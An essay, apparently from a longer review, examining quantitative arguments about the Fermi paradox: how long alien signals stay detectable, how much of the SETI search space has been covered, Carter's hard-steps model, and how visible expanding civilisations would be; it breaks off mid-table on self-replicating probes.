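A source can be in our past light cone and still be unobservable today, because its signals have come and gone. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković build on a condition that Balbi had set out in 2018. Take a source R light years away that began t years ago and lasts for τ_d years. We can detect it now only if

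t − τ_d ≤ R ≤ t

The right-hand side means that the civilisation's first signals have had time to reach the Earth, and the left-hand side means that its last signals have not yet passed us. Suppose a civilisation 1,000 light years away transmitted from 50,000 years ago until 40,000 years ago. Its last signals passed the Earth 39,000 years ago, before humans had radio receivers.

The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so if a source in it stopped transmitting more than about 100,000 years ago, its last signals have already passed us. If there were any short transmissions in the Galaxy's 10-billion-year history, nearly all of them are now undetectable.

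Balbi and Ćirković calculated how many sources would have had to appear within 1,000 light years of the Earth, over the Galaxy's whole history, for us to expect one to be detectable today. They tried three histories for the rate at which sources appear:

| When sources appear | Each lasts 1,000 years | Each lasts 1 million years | Each lasts 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a steady rate | 10 million | 10,000 | 10 |
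| Most often about 1.5 billion years ago | 6 million | 5,000 | 5 |
| Most often now | 3 million | 3,000 | 3 |

Roughly 10 million star systems lie within that distance, so if sources arose at a steady rate and each transmitted for a thousand years, every one of those systems would have to have produced a source at some time. Assuming a rate that peaks today instead of a steady one changes the result only about threefold, while changing how long transmissions last alters it by a thousandfold or more.

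A sudden change in the birth rate would matter more than these smooth ones. Suppose civilisations began to appear only a million years ago, at a rate of one per century. At most 10,000 signals could be crossing the Earth, but if each lasted a billion years, B × τ_d would give 10 million. Grimaldi finds that treating the rate as steady is a good approximation if the rate changes only over periods longer than about 300,000 years and transmissions last less than that. For longer transmissions, we need to know when civilisations could first have arisen.

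### Why a detected source would probably be old

The bias towards transmissions that stay detectable for longer also affects how old a detected source is likely to be. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) compares the bias to what you would see walking through an old forest. Trees that live for over a thousand years might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow there but 10% of those standing today, because the others die so much sooner.

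They assume that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, which is what we would get if every source had the same chance of ending in any given year. In that case, the sources we detect last on average twice as long as sources in general.

We would usually find a source partway through its life. In the exponential model, the average age of detected sources equals the average lifetime of all sources, which is 1,000 years in this example. About 90% of detected sources would be more than a century old, which is roughly how long we have been sending radio waves into space. For half of them to be younger than a century, the average lifetime would have to be about 144 years.

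That calculation takes the average lifetime as known. Kipping and colleagues treat it as unknown and use our own survival so far as their only evidence. They find that a detected source is more likely than not to be older than us, as long as we allow for average lifetimes of up to about 2.7 times our present age, or 270 years if we count our age from the start of radio. Almost everyone in the debate would accept that condition.

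The exponential distribution is harder to defend. It fits the lifespans of families of organisms in the fossil record and of past human civilisations, but neither is much evidence of how long radio transmitters last. Balbi and Ćirković tried a flatter distribution, in which a source was as likely to last between 100 and 1,000 years as between 100 million and a billion. They simulated a million sources and kept those detectable from Earth. Almost all of these lasted more than about a million years, and half had been running for over 100 million.

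Their claim that this holds for any underlying distribution is too strong. Balbi's later paper with Grimaldi on Lindy's law gives a counterexample, in which s equals 3 and nearly all the detected transmissions last less than 20 years. Balbi and Grimaldi also found that, in a search covering the whole Galaxy, such transmissions would most likely have started around 30,000 years ago. That is how long a signal takes to reach us from a typical distance, so the transmitter would have been young when it sent the signal we detected.

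### How much of the search space we have covered

The value of 0.001 for g was only an illustration. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) tried to measure how much searching people have done in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* They describe a radio search by eight quantities: three for position, and one each for sensitivity, frequency, bandwidth, polarisation and how often the signal repeats. Within the limits they set, a complete search would find every transmitter within about 33,000 light years that is at least as powerful as the Arecibo radar, at any frequency from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, even if it could be heard only once a year.

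The searches they added up had covered about 6 × 10^(−18) of this space, equivalent to about 8,000 litres of the Earth's oceans, or somewhere between a large hot tub and a small swimming pool. An earlier estimate by the astronomer Jill Tarter and her colleagues was equivalent to one drinking glass. According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), that estimate was the middle of a range from 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether transmitters last for 100 years or 3 billion.

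One survey shows where such tiny fractions come from. Breakthrough Listen, a large privately funded search, observed 692 stars at frequencies between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz, which covered about 0.03% of the sky and 0.7% of the frequency range. Wright and colleagues count five minutes of observation per star, or about a hundred-thousandth of a year. If we consider only transmitters that are always on, five minutes is enough, and the fraction covered becomes about 100,000 times larger.

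The swimming pool comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that we have searched thoroughly, but we can't use the fraction of search space covered as g, because it counts empty space between the stars as heavily as space around them, and signals that appear once a year as heavily as constant ones. If g were 6 × 10^(−18), every one of the Galaxy's habitable planets could be sending us a detectable signal and we would still almost certainly have heard nothing. If transmitters are mostly constant, narrowband and near stars, g is much larger. If they mostly use methods that nobody has looked for, g could be zero.

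A search result is more useful when it limits how common a particular type of transmitter could be. Astronomers usually state a transmitter's strength as the power it would need if it sent equally in all directions, which for the Arecibo radar was about 2 × 10^13 watts. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) reanalyses Breakthrough Listen observations by counting all the stars in the telescope's view, including those too faint or distant to be in catalogues. It uses a model of the Galaxy to estimate that 1,229 pointings included about 6.2 million stellar objects. This implies that at most about one in 100,000 star systems, out to roughly 8,000 light years, has a transmitter of at least 5 × 10^16 watts that is on nearly all the time.

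If that limit held throughout a galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would still allow about a million such transmitters. With B at 0.01 a year, each could last for 100 million years. The limit also applies only to transmitters at least around 2,500 times as powerful as the Arecibo radar.

Other surveys give up sensitivity to cover more sky. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes a low-frequency search of the whole visible sky with an antenna array in California. The search would have caught a steady narrowband transmitter of 1.2 × 10^14 watts, about six times the strength of the Arecibo radar, at 33 light years. The power needed for detection grows with the square of the distance, so at 3,300 light years the limit is 1.2 × 10^18 watts. About 100 million stars lie within that distance, but the search could rule out only enormously powerful transmitters around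 most of them.

Radio searches favour narrowband signals because nothing in nature produces a signal that narrow. But a civilisation whose transmitters had changed as ours have might produce only broadband radio noise. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) looks for this kind of emission in a survey by the Very Large Array in New Mexico. Stars also emit broadband radio waves, as do distant galaxies that happen to lie behind them, so such a search can only find emission that nobody has explained, and most of the work is ruling out natural sources.

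The problem of narrow beams is extreme for lasers. Grimaldi and colleagues note that a laser sent through a ten-metre telescope spreads by only about 0.02 arcseconds. At 100 light years the beam would be narrower than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To reach us deliberately, the sender would have to aim at the point where the Earth will be when the light arrives. Otherwise, we would see a laser only if the sender pointed so many in different directions that one hit us by accident. Finding none is therefore weak evidence about how many civilisations use them.

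### What follows if we have been missing signals

In *Undetected past contacts with technological species*, Grimaldi (2026) tests whether searching harder would soon succeed if g is small. He supposes that some number of signals crossed the Earth unnoticed in the 65 years since the first search, and calculates how many we must have missed for there to be at least a 95% chance that something is detectable now.

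If signals are long-lived and our telescopes could detect them from anywhere in the Galaxy, we would need to have missed only five for it to be likely that one is there now. Each missed signal is evidence of how often signals occur, and in his model each one halves the chance that nothing is there now, so five reduce it to about 3%. If we can detect signals only within 1,000 light years, we would need to have missed about 10,000. The numbers are far larger for short-lived signals. If each lasted a day, we would need to have missed about 100,000, even with the whole Galaxy in range.

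Beaming does not change these results. If only one signal in a million points at us, there must be a million times as many signals to account for those we missed, so the two effects cancel.

Grimaldi describes 10,000 missed signals as roughly one every two days. That is misleading for long-lived signals, because nearly all of them would have been crossing the Earth for the whole 65 years. He also argues that such numbers are implausible by comparing them with the number of habitable planets within the search distance, but his model allows the missed signals to come from anywhere in the Galaxy. He takes the Galaxy to have about 10 billion habitable planets, so 10,000 signals would be one for every million. It is also the number in the second row of the table above.

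His other result is more secure. Even with a 95% chance that something is detectable, we should expect only three or four detectable signals in the whole volume we can search. For long-lived signals to give us that chance while we missed fewer than one per year of searching, we have to be able to detect them out to about 12,000 light years, a range that includes billions of stars. We could avoid this conclusion by assuming that nearly all transmitters lie within 1,000 light years of us, or that they became common only in the last thousand years or so, but both assumptions are rather contrived. So a small g explains past silence well but gives us little reason to expect a discovery soon.

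### A 5,000-year limit on civilisations

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, argue that if intelligent life is common, technological civilisations last for at most about 5,000 years. They assume that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like habitable planets, and that each produces exactly one technological civilisation during the 5 billion years it can support life. On average, then, a new civilisation appears every 5,000 years. If each lasted longer than that, more than one would exist at a time on average, and they take the silence to rule this out.

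In the terms used here, B is 0.0002 a year and g is 1. Changing one input at a time changes the limit as follows:

| Habitable planets | Fraction producing a civilisation | g | Limit on lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.001 | 5 million |

The first three rows span the range of habitable planets that Rahvar and Rouhani consider plausible. Even the 5,000 years is a weaker limit than it seems, because when we expect one detection, there is still a 37% chance of getting none. Using the usual 95% standard would triple every figure in the last column.

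The assumption that every habitable planet produces a civilisation rests on the claim that evolution tends towards complexity and so will eventually produce technological intelligence. Rahvar and Rouhani estimate that about a billion species have lived on Earth. Only one has built a radio transmitter, after about 4 billion of the 5 billion years they allow. This fits their claim, but it fits equally well with our having been very lucky. They accept that if a smaller fraction of habitable planets produced civilisations, those civilisations could have longer lifetimes.

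They have no term for how well we have searched, on the grounds that our light cone gives us a complete record of the Galaxy's activity over the past 100,000 years, so the signals of any civilisation that broadcast in that time should be reaching us now. Balbi's condition shows why this is wrong. At any given time, we receive light from only one moment in each star's history. The light now reaching us from a star 1,000 light years away left it 1,000 years ago, and we are receiving none from the rest of the 100,000 years. For most stars, nobody has searched even the light we do receive for signals.

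Later in the paper they say that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are fully consistent with the silence, because civilisations could exist at the same time without finding one another. This is more reasonable than their headline limit of 5,000 years, and largely withdraws it. They do stress that the limit is an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. But the bound follows only if we accept all of those assumptions and also assume that we would have noticed any other civilisation in the Galaxy.

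### Whether anyone has had time to answer us

The formula assumes that civilisations transmit regardless of who is listening. They might instead transmit only to planets where they have already detected technology. If life is common, Earth's oxygen-rich atmosphere would not be unusual, and they would have had reason to signal us only once we began to emit radio waves.

Those waves have travelled only about 100 light years. As Grimaldi and colleagues point out, only a civilisation within about 50 light years could have received them and sent a reply that has reached us by now. Around 2,000 stars lie within that distance. If 10,000 civilisations were scattered among the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, the chance that one of them lived that close would be about one in 5,000.

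The chance of a reply grows as our signals spread. The "contact era" begins when a civilisation can expect to have had a reply to its radio transmissions. With 10,000 civilisations in the Galaxy, neighbours are typically about 1,000 light years apart, so the contact era begins about 2,000 years after a civilisation's first transmissions. With a million, it begins after about 400 years. Civilisations that stop transmitting and listening before then would rarely exchange messages, even if there were thousands of them at any one time.

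These distances are optimistic, since a signal can reach a star but be too weak for anyone there to detect. But the argument works only if every civilisation waits for signs of technology before it transmits. Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, and a single long-lived civilisation interested in living planets could have been sending signals here since long before we could receive them. The delay also doesn't explain why we haven't picked up a beacon that broadcasts in all directions, or radio leakage not meant for us.

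## Dating the rise of civilisations from our own history

Silence is evidence against the existence of other civilisations only if they could have appeared early enough for us to notice them. Hart's argument and the count of signals crossing the Earth both assume that civilisations began to appear long ago. Neither works if the first civilisations in the Galaxy arose at about the same time as ours.

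We can date the rise of only one civilisation, our own. The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, when the Galaxy was already more than 5 billion years old, and humans built their first radio telescopes in the last century. If other planets develop at the same pace, those that formed two billion years before the Earth would have had radio telescopes two billion years ago. But the Earth's pace may not be typical, since observers can arise only on planets where they evolve before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

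### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of 10 billion years. This seemed odd to him, because the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star have nothing directly to do with each other. One might easily have been thousands of times longer than the other. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out the three possibilities he considered for the average time that evolution needs to produce intelligent observers:

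1. It is much shorter than the Sun's life. We should then have found ourselves on a much younger Earth.
2. It is about the same as the Sun's life. This fits what we see but requires a coincidence.
3. It is much longer than the Sun's life. Most planets then run out of time. The few that succeed must do so while their star still shines, and they will probably be well into its life when they do.

Carter chose the third, which needs no coincidence. It implies that intelligent observers are very rare, even on planets like ours.

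### Hard steps

Carter supposed that evolution has to pass through a few "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose there are k of them, they must happen in a fixed order, and each happens at a constant low rate λ once the step before it is complete. The chance that one such step happens within a time t is about λt. If the order did not matter, we could multiply these chances together. But only one of the k! possible orders is right, so the chance of finishing all the steps by time t is about

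P(t) ≈ λ_1 λ_2 … λ_k × t^k / k!

With six steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance of producing observers by 2^6, or 64. A planet habitable for 10 billion years is therefore 64 times as likely to produce them as one habitable for 5 billion. Of the planets that produce observers, only one in 64 does so in the first half of its habitable life.

We can't tell how hard a step was from how long it took on a successful planet. Suppose life typically takes 100 billion years to start, intelligence typically takes another 10,000 billion, and planets stay habitable for 5 billion. About one planet in 80,000 would complete both steps. On those planets, each step would take about 1.7 billion years on average, although the second is a hundred times harder than the first. Both rates are so low that a step, if it happens at all, is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the time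 available. In general, k hard steps divide a successful planet's habitable life into k + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the last stretch is the time that remains after observers appear.

Carter estimated k from how much longer the Earth would stay habitable. He assumed another 5 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models cut this to about 1 billion years because the Sun is getting brighter, so Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues mention other estimates, from four to 12 steps, in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021).

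We can't determine the number of hard steps from one planet. If the Earth is habitable for 5.2 billion years in total, about 19% of that time is left. If there were only one hard step, 19% of the planets that completed it would have that share of their time left or less. If there were 12, about 8% of the planets that completed them all would have that share or more.

The spacing of events on Earth is also weaker evidence than it seems. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells), animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues think this makes the hard-steps model more plausible, but the model makes the gaps equal only when averaged over many planets. On any one planet the steps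 fall at random times, so the longest gap would typically be ten or more times the shortest. The Earth's candidates are more evenly spaced than that, perhaps because some researchers have used even spacing as a test of what counts as a hard step.

Hanson's Great Filter grew out of the same model. *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026), an account of a discussion at an International Astronomical Union symposium, traces his factors of one in a hundred to nine biological steps. Each step would typically take 30 billion years but took about 0.3 billion on Earth.

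Multiplying nine such factors gives one in 10^18, but this overstates the difficulty, because it requires each step to finish within its own 0.3 billion years. If the steps can share 3 billion years in any proportion, the formula for P(t) gives about 3 in 10^15. With Hanson's other two factors, the observable universe would then hold a few thousand expanding civilisations instead of one. For us to be alone, each step would have to take about 70 billion years instead of 30, which is a small change given that nobody knows the figure to within a factor of a thousand.

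### Life's early start

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the first oceans. This may not show that life starts easily, although many people have taken it that way. If evolution needs billions of years to get from microbes to astronomers, planets where life started late have no astronomers yet, and any astronomers who exist will find that life started early on their own planet, however rarely it starts.

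Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much evidence is left after allowing for this. Let λ be the rate at which life starts on a suitable planet. Let a be the time within which life appeared on Earth, and b the longest it could have taken and still left time for us to evolve. Given that life started in time for us to exist, the chance that it started as early as it did is

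(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

If λ is very large, this is close to 1. If λ is tiny, it is close to a/b, because life is then equally likely to start at any moment in the period b. The early start can therefore favour easy life over extremely hard life by a factor of at most b/a. On optimistic assumptions, a is 0.2 billion years and b is 3 billion, so the ratio is 15. On conservative assumptions, they are 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, and the ratio is only 1.1.

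Our conclusions depend heavily on our prior beliefs. Spiegel and Turner preferred to start with equal credence in every order of magnitude of λ. If λ could be anywhere from one start per thousand billion years to a thousand starts per billion years, the chance that it is below one per billion years begins at 50%. The optimistic evidence reduces this to 12%. But if we allow rates so low that life would start only once in the observable universe, the same evidence leaves the chance at more than a third. An earlier analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had found that life was probably common. Spiegel and Turner showed that this result came almost entirely from the prior that Lineweaver and Davis had implicitly assumed.

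Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, reaches a more optimistic answer. His method, introduced in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), treats the rate at which intelligence evolves as unknown too, and looks for the value least favourable to easy life. For the dates he uses, the odds in favour of a fast start are then at least T/(2a), where T is how long the Earth is habitable and a is the time within which life appeared. Fossils that put a at 0.7 billion years give odds of about 4 to 1. A recent genetic study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which reduces a to 0.2 billion years and raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the 10 to 1 threshold that statisticians conventionally use for strong evidence.

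Kipping warns that the new date may not hold up, and that planets like the early Earth might be rare. His model also treats everything between the first life and human intelligence as a single step. If there were several hard steps, life would have had to start earlier to leave time for them, and the 2 in the formula would become k, the number of hard steps including the origin of life. With six hard steps, the odds fall from 13 to 1 to about 4 to 1. So the early start is some evidence that life begins easily, but that evidence is weaker if Carter was right that hard steps followed.

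*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects this kind of correction, arguing that we should judge the probabilities as they stood before life began, when the Earth could count as a typical lifeless planet. This argument would be good if someone had picked out the Earth in advance and then watched it, but we are discussing the Earth because life arose on it. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) counts the fact that anyone exists as further evidence about the rate, which raises the dispute between the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions.

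Life might also have a deadline for starting. Wilman and his colleagues describe the "Gaian bottleneck", a hypothesis that young planets soon become uninhabitable unless life takes hold and helps regulate their climate. If so, life starts early or never, and its early start on Earth is almost no evidence that it starts easily. Spiegel and Turner get their ratio of 1.1 from a similar assumption, that life can begin only during a planet's first 1.4 billion years.

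### How rare the timing makes us

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extended Spiegel and Turner's method to a chain of steps: the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each step, they began with equal credence in every order of magnitude of its average waiting time, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^10 billion years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, allowing for the fact that we could only observe a planet where every step had finished in time.

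The table gives their credence, before and after this update, that an Earth-like planet has more than a given chance of producing intelligence while it is habitable.

| Steps included | Chance above 1% | Chance above 1 in 10^12 | Chance above 1 in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
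| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

The fossil record changes these figures because it rules out fast steps. A step that took 2 billion years on Earth is very unlikely to have an average waiting time of a million years. But we can't use the record to distinguish a step that takes 100 billion years on average from one that takes a billion times longer, because both would look the same on a planet where the step happened to occur. We therefore have some evidence that intelligence is unlikely to arise on a given Earth-like planet, but the extremely small estimates of that chance depend on the longest waiting times that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose to allow.

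Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. With three steps, we would have to cap each average waiting time at about 40 billion years to have even 10% credence that an Earth-like planet has more than a 10% chance of producing intelligence. They consider such a cap unreasonable when so little is known about how the steps happened. A second, independent case of a step would be much better evidence that the step is easy than an earlier date for it would be. Multicellular life, for example, has arisen more than 40 times, so it can't be very hard. But finding eukaryotes that lived 3 billion years ago would still not rule out an average wait of over 1,000 billion years.

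### Waiting for the right environment

Carter dismissed the possibility that evolution is fast because he could think of no reason why it should have been delayed on Earth. Mills and colleagues, who include specialists in the Earth's early history, think a lack of oxygen is an obvious reason. The air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of the Earth's history and reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of that history had passed. People can't live permanently with much less than half of today's oxygen level, and open fires need nearly 90% of it. Humans may therefore have arrived late because there was too little oxygen for them earlier, even if no step in their evolution was improbable.

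They also question whether a step must be improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Earlier cases may have died out without a trace. The ancestor of plants and most algae acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if a group that small had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have heard of it. Alternatively, the first success may prevent a second. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

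Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to hard steps, not disproved them. Oxygen-rich air should be common on old Earth-like planets if their alternative is right, and rare if life or photosynthesis is a hard step.

Their explanation still leaves Carter's coincidence to explain, because oxygen took a time comparable to the Sun's lifetime to build up. Mills and colleagues suggest that slow geological changes, such as the cooling of the Earth's interior, may have determined how long this took, and that other planets may go through the same changes faster, more slowly or never. Oxygen also doesn't account for every delay. There was probably enough of it for eukaryotes by about 2.2 billion years ago, but the oldest eukaryote fossils are about 1.8 billion years old.

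Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already added oxygen to their model by making the last two steps impossible until the environment was ready. This made fast steps more credible, but it still left more than 60% credence that intelligence has less than a one in 10^12 chance of arising on a planet like ours. The result again relies on a prior that allows enormous waiting times, so it does not refute Mills and colleagues. The two groups disagree mainly about whether such waiting times deserve serious credence when ordinary geology could explain the dates.

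### Why we seem to be early

Hard steps also make it puzzling that we orbit a yellow star rather than a red dwarf. Red dwarfs are small, dim stars, the most common kind, and last for around a trillion years. If their planets stay habitable for that long, they have about 200 times as long as the Earth to complete the steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that such a planet would be between 10,000 and 10 billion times as likely as the Earth to produce intelligence, depending on the number of steps.

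We are also early in the history of the universe, which is about 14 billion years old. If six steps are hard even on a planet that lasts a trillion years, about one in 130 billion of the civilisations on such planets would arise in the first 14 billion years. If each step takes only 100 billion years on average, the fraction is still about one in 100 million.

The simplest explanation is that red dwarf planets are rarely habitable. Red dwarfs produce violent flares, and a planet close enough to be warm may always keep the same side facing its star. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this as a prediction of their model, and think something must make red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable than Earth. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) similarly notes that, if there are hard steps, it would be surprising that we orbit a yellow star unless planets with a permanent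 day side are uninhabitable. Better climate models and telescopes could test this.

Another way to explain our earliness is to drop the assumption of hard steps. If a suitable planet reliably produces a civilisation after about 5 billion years, staying habitable for a trillion years makes it little more likely to produce one. Alternatively, later civilisations may never get the chance to arise. A 2021 model by Hanson and colleagues, which takes our earliness as an input, supposes that expanding civilisations fill the available space first. Some philosophers would object to the puzzle itself, because they think we should compare ourselves only with observers who exist at around our own time.

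We could also be early. That would be extremely lucky, but it would explain the silence very well, because almost all civilisations would have yet to arise.

### Resetting the whole Galaxy

Carter compared the time evolution takes only with the lifetime of a star. *Cosmic Irony* points out that if catastrophes regularly wipe out complex life across the Galaxy, the time between them matters more than the star's lifetime. The astronomer James Annis had proposed in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999) that gamma-ray bursts cause such catastrophes. These bursts are brief, extremely powerful flashes of radiation from events such as colliding neutron stars.

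Annis assumed that each gamma-ray burst kills most land life throughout its galaxy, probably by destroying the ozone layers that protect planets from ultraviolet light. He estimated that bursts once struck the Galaxy every few million years but now do so only about every 220 million. He also estimated that land animals need about 200 million years to produce intelligence. On these estimates, civilisations were impossible for most of the Galaxy's history and became possible in many places at about the same time. He called this a phase transition, like water freezing once it gets cold enough.

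The change would be less sudden than Annis suggests. Bursts come at random, so there would sometimes have been long gaps even when they were more frequent. On his figures, we should expect about three gaps of at least 200 million years to have begun more than a billion years ago. Each would have given land animals on other planets enough time, if such animals already existed.

The assumption that one burst can sterilise the Galaxy is also doubtful. Wilman and his colleagues note that each burst emits radiation in beams only a few degrees wide, so it would take many bursts to affect every region, and that water shields life in the sea. They put the present rate of catastrophic gamma-ray bursts at the Earth at about 0.2 per billion years, compared with one per billion years when the Earth formed. These rates are too low to have held back land life for most of the Galaxy's history, although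 some other estimates are higher. They say new simulations are needed to find out whether a phase transition could happen.

### Which histories make silence unsurprising

If hard steps make the chance of intelligence less than one in 10^12 per planet, a galaxy with 10 billion habitable planets would probably contain no one else. Silence would then be unsurprising however long civilisations last and however well we search.

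If intelligence usually follows once the environment is ready, silence is harder to explain. Suppose each of those 10 billion planets produces one civilisation, at a steady rate over 10 billion years, so that one arises every year. If each is detectable for 100 years and we would notice one signal in a thousand, we expect 0.1 detections and have a 90% chance of hearing nothing. But billions of civilisations would have had more than a billion years to reach us, so the lack of visible occupation would need another explanation. Perhaps almost none of them expand, or very few planets start with the conditions that allowed oxygen to build up here.

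Galaxy-wide resetting makes it less surprising that the Galaxy is unoccupied, but only if expansion is slow. If civilisations had arisen at a steady rate over 10 billion years, 99% of those before ours would be more than 100 million years older than ours. After a recent reset, nearly all could be less than 100 million years older than ours. If crossing the Galaxy takes about 100 million years, as Annis assumed, they might still be on their way. If it takes only the 2 million years that Hart allowed, even a civilisation 10 million years older than ours would have had plenty of time.

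Resetting does not help explain the lack of signals, because it would concentrate the Galaxy's civilisations in the present, when we are listening. *Cosmic Irony* treats this as a reason for searchers to be optimistic.

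## Allowing for civilisations that expand

Garrett's detection window closes when a civilisation's technology advances beyond what our instruments can detect. But an expanding civilisation visibly changes each region it occupies before moving on to the next, so it stays visible, and takes up more of the sky over time, until it reaches us.

### The gap between light and arrival

Suppose a civilisation D light years away begins to expand at speed v. Light from its first visible works reaches us after D/c years, and its frontier reaches us after D/v years. The time we have to see it coming is therefore

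D(1/v − 1/c)

If a civilisation starts 100 million light years away and expands at half the speed of light, its light takes 100 million years to reach us and its frontier takes 200 million, so we could watch it for 100 million years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, the frontier arrives only about a million years after the light.

In that million years we would see the frontier cross the whole 100 million light years, so it would appear to approach at about 99 times the speed of light. It would actually be moving slower than light, but it follows so closely behind its own light that the light from its whole journey reaches us over a much shorter time than the journey took.

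A million years is plenty of time for astronomers to notice an expanding civilisation. But it is very short compared with the billions of years over which civilisations could have arisen, so at any moment few places would have been reached by a civilisation's light but not yet by its frontier.

### How many we should see

Suppose that expanding civilisations are equally likely to begin anywhere, and that space itself isn't expanding. Take all those that began t years ago. Light has reached us from the ones within a distance ct, which fill a sphere of volume (4/3)π(ct)³. Frontiers have reached us from the ones within vt, which fill a smaller sphere of volume (4/3)π(vt)³. The smaller sphere is (v/c)³ of the larger one, so the fraction that we could see but that have not yet arrived is

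1 − (v/c)³

This fraction is 87.5% at 0.5c, 27% at 0.9c and 3% at 0.99c. It is the same for every t, so it applies whether civilisations arise at a constant or changing rate. It also holds in an expanding universe. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) derives a formula for this case in which the volume a frontier can cover is still proportional to the cube of its speed, if it keeps the same speed relative to the galaxies it passes.

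The correct power is the third, because the light and the frontier have had the same time to travel, so only the three dimensions of space make a difference. A comment on the informal essay *Annihilating aliens & Rare Earth suggest early filter* puts the fraction at 0.9c at 35%, apparently by using the fourth power. The volume of a light cone grows as the fourth power of time only if time is counted as a dimension.

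If n human-stage civilisations are expected in our past light cone and each has a chance p of becoming an expanding one, we should expect np expanding civilisations to have begun there. If they begin independently of one another, the chance of seeing none, given that none has reached us, is

P(we see none, given that we are not overrun) = e^(−np(1 − (v/c)³))

Here np includes civilisations that never arose because an earlier one had already taken their place. Counting them doesn't change the chance of seeing none, because we would be able to see the earlier civilisation.

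With np equal to 10, the results are:

| Speed | Chance that none has reached us | Chance of seeing none, if none has reached us |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 29% | 0.016% |
| 0.9c | 0.07% | 6.7% |
| 0.99c | 0.006% | 74% |

Anyone who has not been overrun would almost certainly see an expanding civilisation if such civilisations spread at half the speed of light, but would probably see an empty sky if they spread at 0.99c. This is an observation selection effect. If expanding civilisations prevent others from arising in the places they occupy, every human-stage civilisation is somewhere they have not yet reached. When they spread at nearly the speed of light, their light has not yet reached most of those places either.

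The two percentages in each row multiply to e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Faster expansion therefore leaves unchanged the chance that a given place is both unoccupied and has an empty sky. It makes the place less likely to be unoccupied, but makes an empty sky more likely if the place is unoccupied. The self-indication and self-sampling assumptions can disagree about whether our own existence counts as evidence against a large np.

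If we take it as given that we have not been overrun, seeing nothing limits np to about 3.4, with 95% confidence, for civilisations expanding at 0.5c. The limit rises steeply with expansion speed, to about 11 at 0.9c and 100 at 0.99c.

*Annihilating aliens & Rare Earth suggest early filter* points out that the selection effect can't explain why we see no civilisations at our own stage, since they would not have overrun us. If such civilisations were common and almost all of them died out, we should see some of the young ones, so the essay concludes that the filter is probably behind us. But as another comment says, our telescopes could detect a civilisation like ours only within a few light years, so seeing none is weak evidence that they are rare.

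### Whether expansion is feasible

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also travel between galaxies, because the main difference is a longer wait. Their plan relies on self-replicating probes (von Neumann probes), which build copies of themselves from whatever material they find, so a few can settle a galaxy.

In the plan, automated factories take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into mirrors and other equipment in orbit around the Sun. The first mirrors supply the energy to mine material for more of them, so the work speeds up, and the whole project takes about 31 years. The completed swarm, known as a Dyson swarm, captures a third of the Sun's output and powers machines that fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach.

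Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator. It also has to carry fuel to slow down when it arrives, and the amount rises steeply with speed:

| Rocket used for braking | Launch speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million |
| Matter and antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion |

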